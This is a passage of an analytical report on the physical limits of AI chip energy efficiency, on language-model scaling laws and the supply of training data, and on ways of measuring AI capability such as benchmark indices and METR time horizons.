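Ho and colleagues begin their estimate of the energy per switch with the Landauer limit, which they give as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. That figure is kT, but the limit is kT ln 2, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The error doesn't affect their result, because they take their range from earlier studies of how much energy a transistor needs to work reliably. The range is 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or about 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit. Switching a gate in a current chip takes at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules.

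The estimate of the number of switches per operation starts from a published design for a 4-bit multiplier, which needs 368 transistors. This is rounded down to 300 to allow for some optimisation. Typically only a tenth of the transistors in a circuit switch at a given moment, so the minimum is about 30 switches per operation.

Real chips also need transistors to control the computation and move data. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, or about 148,000 for each 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle. If a third of them are used for 16-bit arithmetic, that is roughly ten times as many as the multipliers alone would need. Ho and colleagues therefore set the upper end at 3,000 switches, which assumes tenfold overhead and no saving from idle transistors. Combined with the energy per switch, this gives between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule if wires use no energy.

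Wires use energy because a chip has to charge a wire to send a signal along it. A wire's capacitance has stayed at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre since at least 2007. Making wires thinner increases their resistance, which slows the signal. Better insulation could lower the capacitance by a factor of about four at most, but the materials tend to be too brittle to manufacture with. Spacing the wires further apart makes the chip larger, so signals take longer to cross it. Ho and colleagues still allow for a tenfold reduction as an optimistic bound.

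Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 has about 240 nanometres of wire to charge per transistor, roughly five times the spacing between transistor gates in a leading manufacturing process. Under the industry's roadmap, that spacing would fall only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, which would give 190 nanometres of wire. The smallest transistor they consider possible is 2.5 nanometres wide, which would give 12.5 nanometres of wire. They assume one wire per switch, so the number of wires, like the number of switches, ranges from 30 to 3,000.

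Voltage matters most, because it enters the formula squared. Current chips run at about 0.7 volts. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but at that level the difference between on and off is so small that correcting the errors would probably use up the energy saved. Ho and colleagues assume a range of 0.1 to 0.6 volts, and the wire energy is 36 times lower at the bottom of that range than at the top. They also found that leakage current from idle transistors is small enough to ignore.

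Multiplying the extremes gives a range of 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule for the wires alone. (Ho and colleagues' table gives 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸, but elsewhere they put the optimistic end near 10¹⁹.) This range spans more than five orders of magnitude, which is too wide to be much use, but the quantities are very unlikely to all lie at the same extreme. Ho and colleagues therefore ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws each quantity at random from its range and calculates the total energy. Within a range, a value was as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. Because some quantities may depend on one another in unknown ways, they also correlated many of the draws, which widened the spread of results.

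The simulation's central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit FLOP per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. A hand calculation using the midpoint of each range gives a similar figure, about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, with transistors and wires using almost the same energy. The simulated value is lower because high energy use in either transistors or wires makes the total high, however little the other uses.

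To compare this with the H100, Ho and colleagues convert it to 16-bit operations. Doubling the number of bits quadruples the gates a simple multiplier needs, so they divide by 16 and get 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, so the estimate allows a 207-fold improvement. They put the chance that gains will stop before that point at 50 per cent.

The conversion from 4 to 16 bits is uncertain. On current chips, halving the number of bits per value only about doubles the operations per joule. If the ceiling scaled the same way, going from 4 to 16 bits would lower it by a factor of four, leaving it about 840 times above the H100.

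The estimate is also too generous because it assumes that data travels only along wires as short as those inside an arithmetic unit. Reading a bit from a chip's main memory takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, so reading one 16-bit number uses more than a hundred times the energy that an H100 uses for an average operation. A chip near the ceiling would have to reuse each number a great many times or read it from much closer memory.

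The estimate covers only digital chips that store information as charge, keep memory separate from arithmetic, and turn the energy used in each switching operation into heat. It leaves out analogue and optical computing, chips that calculate inside their memory, carbon nanotube wiring and reversible computing.

### How much room is left

The B200 performs 62 per cent more operations per joule than the H100, which reduces the remaining possible improvement from 207-fold to about 128-fold. A 207-fold improvement is 7.7 doublings, and the B200 accounts for 0.7 of them.

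New manufacturing processes will bring chips closer to the physical limits. In June 2026 IBM announced what it calls a sub-1-nanometre process. (Such names label generations of technology and aren't measurements. In a 3-nanometre process, the transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart.) Lee (2026) reports in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* that a test chip was up to 70 per cent more energy-efficient than IBM's 2-nanometre chip of 2021, and that products could follow within about five years. Even a 70 per cent improvement between 2021 and 2026 is only about 11 per cent a year. If other manufacturers' processes improve at a similar rate, most of the 40 per cent annual trend has to come from chip design.

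The table shows how many years it would take to use up the remaining room for improvement at each of the two trends from the previous section. The CMOS rows start from the H100 in late 2022, and the last row starts from Forethought's figure for early 2025.

| Ceiling | FLOP per joule | Room | Years at 40% a year | Years at 26% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS, one standard deviation low | 5.8 × 10¹³ (16-bit) | 41-fold | 11 | 16 |
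| CMOS, central estimate | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ (16-bit) | 207-fold | 16 | 23 |
| CMOS, one standard deviation high | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ (16-bit) | 1,000-fold | 21 | 30 |
| Landauer limit, ten erasures per operation | 3 × 10¹⁹ (8-bit) | 3 million-fold | 44 | 65 |

If efficiency grew 40 per cent a year, CMOS chips would reach the central estimate around 2038, or about four years later under the more generous conversion to 16 bits. Growth is unlikely to stay steady up to the ceiling, because voltage, wiring and transistor size will probably reach their own limits at different times, and the pace should slow as each one does. The last row also assumes that a successor to CMOS appears in time to continue the trend.

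### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only when a machine loses information. An adder that replaces two numbers with their sum loses information, because 4 could have come from 2 + 2 or from 1 + 3. If the adder returns the sum and one of the original numbers, subtraction recovers the other, so no information is lost. A reversible computer performs only steps that can be run backwards like this.

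Landauer gave up on such a machine because the leftover numbers would soon fill its memory. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) reports that his IBM colleague Charles Bennett solved the problem in 1973. The computer runs the calculation forwards, copies the answer, and then runs it backwards, which returns all the working memory to its original state without erasing anything. This takes twice as long, and Bennett later found ways to trade time against memory.

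A reversible computer still needs blank memory to hold the copy of its answer. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, warn that preparing blank memory takes energy, and that omitting this energy can make a reversible machine's efficiency look unlimited. For a large calculation with a small answer, this energy is trivial. A model with four trillion 16-bit parameters takes up 6.4 × 10¹³ bits, and at the Landauer limit a computer could clear that much memory with about 2 × 10⁻⁷ joules.

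Avoiding erasure saves little unless the circuits also stop wasting energy when they switch. A conventional chip applies its full voltage at once, and the rush of current heats the wires and transistors. Adiabatic circuits raise and lower the voltage gradually and recover most of the charge for the next operation. For a circuit with capacitance C, resistance R and voltage V, the heat from a slow, steady ramp lasting a time t is approximately

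**heat per charge = C × V² × (R × C ÷ t)**

A reversible computer that takes twice as long to do a computation produces half as much heat. Hannah Earley, then at the University of Cambridge, gave a rigorous account of this relation in 2022, according to Quanta Magazine. Earley told the science site FirstPrinciples that a chip running at half the speed uses a quarter of the energy. This refers to energy per second, which falls to a quarter because each operation uses half as much energy and the chip performs half as many of them. Two such chips match the speed of the original at half its power. AI suits this approach because many chips can work on one calculation in parallel.

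The saving requires a lot more hardware. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. If a reversible chip had the same price and power use, a developer who bought a second one and ran both at half speed would spend another $30,000 to save $1,500. Buying the extra chip would make more sense if chips became much cheaper, or if the developer couldn't get more power at any reasonable price. Ho and colleagues note that the cost of electricity is already becoming comparable to the cost of manufacturing the chips, before the maker's markup.

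Reversible chips would also change how operations depend on power. If the energy per operation is proportional to speed, a chip's power is proportional to the square of its speed. Supplying the same chips with ten times the power would make them only 3.2 times as fast, so the elasticity of operations with respect to power would be one half. To get ten times the operations from ten times the power, the developer would also need ten times as many chips. Ten times as many chips on the original power supply would perform 3.2 times the operations, at least until leakage used most of the power.

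Prototypes are far from this ideal. Earley co-founded Vaire Computing, a London company where Frank now works. In August 2025, Vaire tested a reversible chip, Ice River, with an on-chip power supply that swings energy back and forth like a pendulum. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that the chip used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Kahn's (2025) *Startup working on 'reversible computing' chip for AI* reports that the company had claimed a 50 per cent saving in initial tests a few months earlier.

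A 30 per cent saving means 1.4 times the operations per joule, about what ordinary AI chips gain in a year. The test chip's circuits were also much simpler than an AI chip's. Earley told eeNews Europe (*Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit*) that its logic was limited to shift registers and adders, and was largely unoptimised because most of the effort went into the power supply. Vaire's second design concentrates on the logic. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs another computing company, told Science News that Vaire was closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but that it still had to scale up and recover more energy.

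### Analogue, optical and quantum computing

Analogue chips represent numbers as voltages or currents, which lets them add numbers by joining wires. They can be very efficient when a few bits of precision are enough. But where thermal noise limits precision, each additional bit roughly quadruples the energy needed, and converting the results to digital form uses additional energy.

Optical links carry data as light, so they avoid using energy to charge wires. At the midpoints of the ranges in Ho and colleagues' model, wires account for half the energy, so eliminating their share would only double the maximum number of operations per joule. The gain could be larger between chips, where moving a bit electrically takes 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ joules. Other designs compute with spikes, as nerve cells do, or with magnetic spins. Perkowitz (2026) discusses several such alternatives in *The physics of novel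 computation*.

The Landauer limit doesn't apply to the basic operations of a quantum computer, because they are reversible, but it does apply when the machine resets the qubits it uses to correct errors. Many designs also need to be cooled to near absolute zero. Quantum computers offer large speed-ups on particular problems, such as factoring large numbers, but not on the matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation in AI training.

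### Operations and energy at the ceiling

If CMOS chips reach the central estimate and then stop improving, the gigawatt site from the previous section would perform about 4 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days, compared with 1.9 × 10²⁷ on H100s. If utilisation and the share of power reaching the chips also stayed fixed, operations would be proportional to energy in practice as well as in the formula, and training compute could grow only through a larger power supply or longer runs. A 10-gigawatt site would perform 4 × 10³⁰ operations in the same 100 days, if its network could keep up. Until chips reach that limit, a developer with a fixed power supply can still perform more operations by replacing its chips, up to about 128 times as many as with B200s.

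A limit on operations doesn't determine how much a model can learn from them. Takahashi and Hayashi apply the Landauer limit to learning itself and show that, under standard assumptions, a system that reuses its memory releases at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit of structure it learns about its environment. The four-trillion-parameter model can hold at most 6.4 × 10¹³ bits. Training it at the gigawatt site would take 8.6 × 10¹⁵ joules, or more than a hundred joules per bit, which is over 22 orders of magnitude above that minimum. Takahashi and Hayashi caution that bits per joule depends on the chosen benchmark and isn't a universal measure of intelligence.

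## From training compute to prediction error

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The error is 0.69 if that probability was 50 per cent and 2.3 if it was 10 per cent. The loss is the average error over a large body of text. Researchers can predict loss from training compute more precisely than they can predict anything else about a model, although loss isn't the same as capability.

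They do this with a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of real training runs. Its simplest form is

**loss = floor + K ÷ computeᵍ**

where K and g are constants. The floor is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used, because a writer can continue most sentences in several ways. The rest is the reducible loss, and the exponent g determines how quickly it shrinks. To fit the law, researchers train many small models by the same method with different amounts of compute, then find the constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. They can then extend the curve to a run that is too expensive to try out.

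According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), these scaling laws have small exponents but are influential because they are accurate over many orders of magnitude. That accuracy is not guaranteed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a scaling law a local empirical model because the slope changes with experimental conditions.

### The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of text and the compute, as long as the other two weren't limiting performance, and the exponent for compute was 0.050. The model's shape, such as its depth and width, hardly mattered. By their estimates, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but train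 it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely did so, and by early 2022 most of the largest models had between 175 and 530 billion parameters but only about 300 billion tokens of training text.

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different conclusion after training more than 400 models. In one of their methods, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes on each. A model that was too small couldn't learn everything in its text, and one that was too large used up the budget before it had seen enough text, so the best size lay in between. They also fitted a formula to all the final losses:

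**loss = E + A ÷ Nᵃ + B ÷ Dᵇ**

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the floor. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training data. All their methods indicated that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for roughly 3.2 times as many of each.

DeepMind tested this against Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, it trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task, and its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a standard rule of thumb.

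### Deriving the compute exponent

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameter. Training compute is therefore about 6 × N × D, and with a fixed budget a larger model means less text. At the best split, the benefit of a slightly larger model exactly cancels the harm from slightly less text:

**a × A ÷ Nᵃ = b × B ÷ Dᵇ**

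The two terms therefore stay in the same ratio as compute grows. Combining this condition with N × D = compute ÷ 6 gives

**N ∝ compute^(b ÷ (a + b))**

**D ∝ compute^(a ÷ (a + b))**

Both terms of the reducible loss then shrink at the same rate:

**reducible loss ∝ 1 ÷ compute^(a × b ÷ (a + b))**

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a at 0.339 and b at 0.285, which gives a compute exponent of 0.155. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart. They fitted the same formula and got 0.348 for a and 0.366 for b, which gives a compute exponent of 0.178.

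| Fit | Loss it applies to | Compute exponent | Cut from ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Total | 0.050 | 11% | 1,000,000 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Above a floor of 1.69 | 0.155 | 30% | About 90 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Above a floor of 1.82 | 0.178 | 34% | About 50 times |

In the running example, the gigawatt run has ten times the training compute, 1.9 × 10²⁷ operations. With 20 tokens per parameter, the model grows from 1.3 trillion to 4 trillion parameters, and its training text from 25 trillion to 80 trillion tokens. Under the 2024 re-fit, the reducible loss falls by a third, from 0.056 to 0.037. The total loss falls by only 1 per cent, from 1.873 to 1.854, because nearly all of it is the irreducible floor.

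The absolute values are less reliable than the reduction of a third, because these runs are thousands of times larger than those used to fit the formula, and the standard error of the floor is 0.03, nearly the whole reducible loss at a gigawatt. On any of these estimates, the relation is far from proportional. If the inverse of the reducible loss grew in proportion to compute, ten times the compute would cut the reducible loss by 90 per cent rather than a third.

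### Why the exponents differ

The two Chinchilla exponents differ because of a mistake in the original fit. The DeepMind team's fitting program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them, and the smaller numbers made it stop before it found the best constants. The team has confirmed this. The original formula also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the team's other methods and the ratio it used for Chinchilla. The re-fit implies about 20, so its exponents are probably better.

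Kaplan and colleagues found a much smaller exponent mainly because their fit left out the floor. If a third of the loss is reducible and that third shrinks with an exponent of 0.155, the total loss shrinks with an exponent of only about 0.05. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that fitting the Chinchilla data without a floor also gives about 0.05. The laws therefore fit similar measurements but diverge when extrapolated. Without a floor, the predicted loss falls towards zero, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that the real curve must flatten before then.

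Their advice on model size differs for another reason, which is that the 2020 study left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reproduced both results with small two-layer models. The best model size and the best amount of text grew at nearly the same rate when they counted those parameters, but model size appeared to grow much faster when they left them out.

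### Are the returns poor?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that scaling laws are evidence of extremely poor returns. In the 2020 results, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times the compute. If accuracy is the inverse of loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the amount of text as the 11th, and the number of parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow that steeply. Ord also points out that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as its predecessor, and that in most fields anyone would expect a noticeable improvement from 70 times the resources.

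The 20th-power estimate depends on a fit with no floor. For the reducible loss, the part above the floor, the compute required grows as roughly the sixth power, and a 70-fold increase cuts that loss by about half. This only partly answers Ord, because if the floor is 1.82, no amount of compute can halve a total loss of 1.87.

Loss has no fixed relation to usefulness. Chinchilla's loss on a standard collection of Wikipedia articles was about 4 per cent lower than Gopher's, though Chinchilla trained on more text and so may have seen some of the articles before. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0, so Chinchilla made about a fifth fewer mistakes. But it did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, and was no less likely to produce toxic text.

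A small change in loss can matter partly because loss is an average per token, and a model has to produce many tokens in a row. The gigawatt run lowers the loss by 0.019 per token. Over a 1,000-token text, that multiplies the probability the model gives to the whole text by e^19, or more than 100 million. This doesn't make the model 100 million times as useful, but it is more than 1 per cent better.

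Ord accepts that the effects of AI on the world may scale much better than its measured quality. He suggests that profits could grow faster than the resources spent, which would explain why a few companies invest as much as they can. His criticism is about the technical return on each unit of compute, and the exponents support it.

### When the text runs out

The Chinchilla formula describes training on fresh text, which is in limited supply. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, after adjusting for quality and repetition. It projects that developers will be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. The gigawatt run would need 80 trillion tokens. A 10-gigawatt run, with about eight times the operations, would need about 225 trillion.

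*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that web text grows by 3 per cent a year, while the compute that developers spend on pre-training grows fourfold each year. Many developers also use more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run.

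Once a developer has used all 300 trillion tokens, more compute can only go towards a larger model. The third term of the formula stops shrinking and becomes a second floor. Under the 2024 re-fit, the next three tenfold increases in compute would cut the reducible loss by 30, 19 and 11 per cent in turn, compared with 34 per cent each time if text were unlimited. These figures may be optimistic, because a model too large for its text can start to memorise it and get worse at predicting new text.

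**Repeated text.** Kim and colleagues limited their models to 200 million tokens of training text. Training on the same text several times lowered the loss at first, but too many passes raised it. Larger models didn't solve the problem, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When the researchers penalized large parameter values much more strongly, up to about 30 times the usual strength, loss fell steadily as the models grew. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered it further.

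They estimate that with unlimited compute, the combined method would match the standard one trained on 5.17 times as much text. If that held for the world's 300 trillion tokens, it would be like having about 1,550 trillion. Under the 20-token rule, training compute grows with the square of the token count, so a developer could use up to 27 times as much compute before text became the limit. But this extrapolates from 200 million tokens to more than a million times as many, and the real gain would be smaller because nobody has unlimited compute.

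Developers can also train models on synthetic text, which is written by a model. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, used a model to rewrite web pages as tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, or explanations of mathematics. When natural text was plentiful, the best share of rewrites in the training data rose from under 10 per cent at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to 32 per cent at 10²². The largest model trained on this mixture used about a tenth as much training compute as the model that wrote the rewrites. It predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than that model, but was slightly worse on average across all 16.

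Their other experiment is closer to the situation of a leading developer, who has no stronger model to learn from. They started with only 5 billion tokens of natural text and used a rewriter that was the same size as the new model and had trained on the same text. When a three-billion-parameter model trained on the natural text alone, its loss began to rise after three passes. Adding rewrites gave a lower loss at every compute budget. However, when the rewriter is as large as the new model, producing a token takes about two thirds as much compute as training on it.

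Other results suggest that the type of synthetic text matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a study of more than 1,000 models, also found that training on a mix with about 30 per cent rephrased text worked well, while training only on generated textbooks gave notably higher loss in many subjects. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) found that improvement in mathematical experiments levelled off at around 300 billion synthetic tokens. Rewriting can therefore extend a limited supply of text, but nobody has shown that it can replace fresh text at the scale of trillions of tokens.

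### Whether the exponents have held or improved

Scaling laws still predict new training runs well. The open-source project Marin trained a series of models called Delphi and published a forecast of the largest model's final loss before training it with 10²³ operations. The forecast relied on runs with 300 times less compute and was within 0.2 per cent of the actual loss, according to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a description of one of the smaller models.

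The exponents have also changed little. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* compares studies from 2020 to 2025 and finds that nearly all the fits without a floor give an exponent of about 0.05. Better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training) haven't made the curve noticeably steeper. Muon, one such optimiser, cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4, but this factor stays about the same as compute grows, so Muon raises algorithmic efficiency without noticeably changing the exponent.

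The same paper raises the possibility that returns diminish faster at large scale. Its own training runs fit a curve with two slopes, with an exponent of about 0.21 at first and 0.03 later. But two slopes fit clearly better than one only when the count of operations includes the vocabulary parameters; otherwise, a single slope with a higher floor fits just as well. The choice of floor also affects the exponent, which ranged from 0.048 to 0.074 for the same runs. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, likewise warns that choices in training and curve fitting can change a study's conclusions.

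The Chinchilla formula may not be the best description. Barkeshli and colleagues fit the same data with a small neural network, without assuming a formula, and got more accurate predictions. The network gave a compute exponent of 0.16, close to the earlier estimates. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which the effects of model size and amount of training text depend on each other, and it mostly extrapolates better than the Chinchilla formula.

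Some changes seem to improve an exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues adjusted how a model's starting values and learning rates depend on its width, and the exponent for model size rose from about 0.35 to 0.5. They call this result preliminary because their models had only two or four layers. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a better compute exponent from building each larger model out of a smaller trained one to reuse the compute that went into it.

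A larger compute exponent would be worth more than a one-time saving because its advantage grows with compute. If the exponent rose from 0.178 to 0.25, ten times the power would cut the reducible loss by 44 per cent instead of 34, and halving that loss would take 16 times the compute instead of about 50.

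## From prediction error to capability

Training a model with ten times the compute cuts its reducible loss by about a third. The measured gain in capability depends heavily on which scale researchers choose.

### Why "linear" needs a unit

Suppose a model gains one point on some capability scale each time its developer multiplies the compute by ten. Capability on that scale grows with the logarithm of compute. Relabelling 1, 2 and 3 points as 10, 100 and 1,000 makes capability proportional to compute without changing the models or their ranking. Relabelling can straighten any curve that always rises, so "capability is linear in compute" means nothing until someone picks a unit that has a meaning outside the scale.

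*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) likens the problem to measuring temperature. Every degree on the Celsius scale is the same size, so it makes sense to ask whether a room is warming faster than before. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero is arbitrary. Ratios need a true zero, as on the kelvin scale. Elasticity compares percentage changes, so it also needs a true zero.

Lewis argues that AI has no scale of either kind. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but not 50 per cent better. A scale with a real unit can still measure the wrong thing. Chess ratings translate into odds of winning, but a model that beats another in 999 of 1,000 coding contests isn't a thousand times better at writing software. Sprinting is easier to measure, because a person who takes twice as long to run 100 metres is about half as fast.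 The closest equivalents for AI are working time and money.

### Single benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Because the score is always between 0 and 100 per cent, a plot of score against the logarithm of compute tends to be an S-curve. The curve is flat while the questions are too hard, steep in the middle, and flat again once the model can answer nearly all of them.

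*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fitted S-curves relating compute to scores on six benchmarks, using thousands of models. Developers had trained these models further after the initial run, for example to follow instructions, and the quality of that work varies a lot. The paper therefore estimated the score that 98 per cent of models with a given amount of compute stay below, which is roughly the best a developer can expect. It fitted each curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. With a perfect fit, 98 per cent of the newer models would fall below the curve at every level of compute. The S-curve missed that target by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute and 2.4 for a more flexible curve.

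At 10²⁴ operations, the curves give 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 54 per cent on hard competition mathematics. On four of the six benchmarks, the error stayed within two points from one period to the next. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve, so the same compute produced higher scores as training methods improved.

When accuracy follows an S-curve, the same increase in compute can raise a model's score more or less than proportionally, depending on how hard the questions are. Suppose ten times the compute multiplies a model's odds of answering correctly by 20. On hard questions, a score of 0.1 per cent would rise to 2 per cent, a twentyfold gain from a tenfold increase in compute. On easier questions, a score of 50 per cent would rise to 95, and a score of 95 would rise to 99.7.

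### Many benchmarks on one scale

Researchers can avoid the flat ends of the curve by joining easy and hard benchmarks into one long scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then chose the values that best fit

**score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))**

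S is a standard S-curve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes above and below that point. No model has to be tested on every benchmark, as long as the sets of benchmarks overlap. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on this method but numbers the scale differently. GPT-5, for example, scored about 2.7 in the paper and 150 on the index.

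The fit uses no information about compute. When Ho and colleagues then compared capability with training compute, they found a roughly straight line against the logarithm:

**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

Here b stands for the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k with the algorithms fixed comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four models of different sizes trained in the same way. The average k was 0.168, with a range from 0.12 to 0.20. Ten times the compute therefore adds about 0.39 units, with a range from 0.28 to 0.46.

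GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so a tenfold increase in power would close a little over a third of the gap. Closing all of it without better algorithms would take about 500 times the compute (190 to 6,300 times, given the range for k). The leading models have improved by about 0.55 units a year because algorithms and compute advanced together.

These results fit Altman's claim that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, but they can't show that intelligence grows less than proportionally. The scale's zero is the difficulty of one particular benchmark, so a score of 2 doesn't mean twice the capability of a score of 1, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C.

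The even spacing also comes partly from the formula. Lewis points out that a different curve in place of S fits the data about as well and would space the models differently. The broad picture would stay the same, because replacing every capability score with the model's rank hardly changes the chart. Lewis is more concerned that people design benchmarks around the models available at the time. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Around then, developers began to train models to reason at length, and researchers released many new tests of reasoning. Those tests separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older tests do, which could account for some of the acceleration. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive.

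### Working time as a unit

METR, a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can do. It pays skilled programmers to attempt software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI on each task several times and fits a curve to its success rate as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a skilled programmer would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the AI usually finishes several times faster.

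*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ho and colleagues converted their capability scores to time horizons with the formula

**time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)**

They fitted the formula to about 60 per cent of the models METR had measured and tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The formula gives just under 4 minutes for GPT-4, compared with METR's estimate of about 4 minutes, and about three hours for GPT-5, compared with METR's 2 hours 17 minutes. A steady rise in the capability score and an exponential rise in the time horizon are therefore two measures of the same progress.

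Horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. That model was released two and a half months after one with a horizon of about five hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks were too short to reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, it published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

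The individual figures are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January 2026, METR was using 31 tasks longer than eight hours, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the lengths of the rest (METR, 2026). Errors in task lengths tend to inflate the horizons of the best models. One correction would cut those horizons by about 30 per cent, though METR (2026) couldn't rule out a cut as small as zero or as large as 60 per cent.

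The growth rate is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in human times included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. Elasticity depends on ratios between horizons, so errors that shift them all by the same factor don't affect it.

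METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas much paid work depends on colleagues, background knowledge and unclear goals. METR reported time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, according to a list of cautions by one of the measure's developers. The November update also covered work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

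Lewis raises a more basic objection, questioning whether time is the right unit for capability. By METR's estimates, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that single update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the horizon grows exponentially because the time a person needs rises exponentially with a task's difficulty. A mathematics student might take an hour to solve an exam problem that someone else would need weeks of study to solve, yet few people would call the student hundreds of times more capable.

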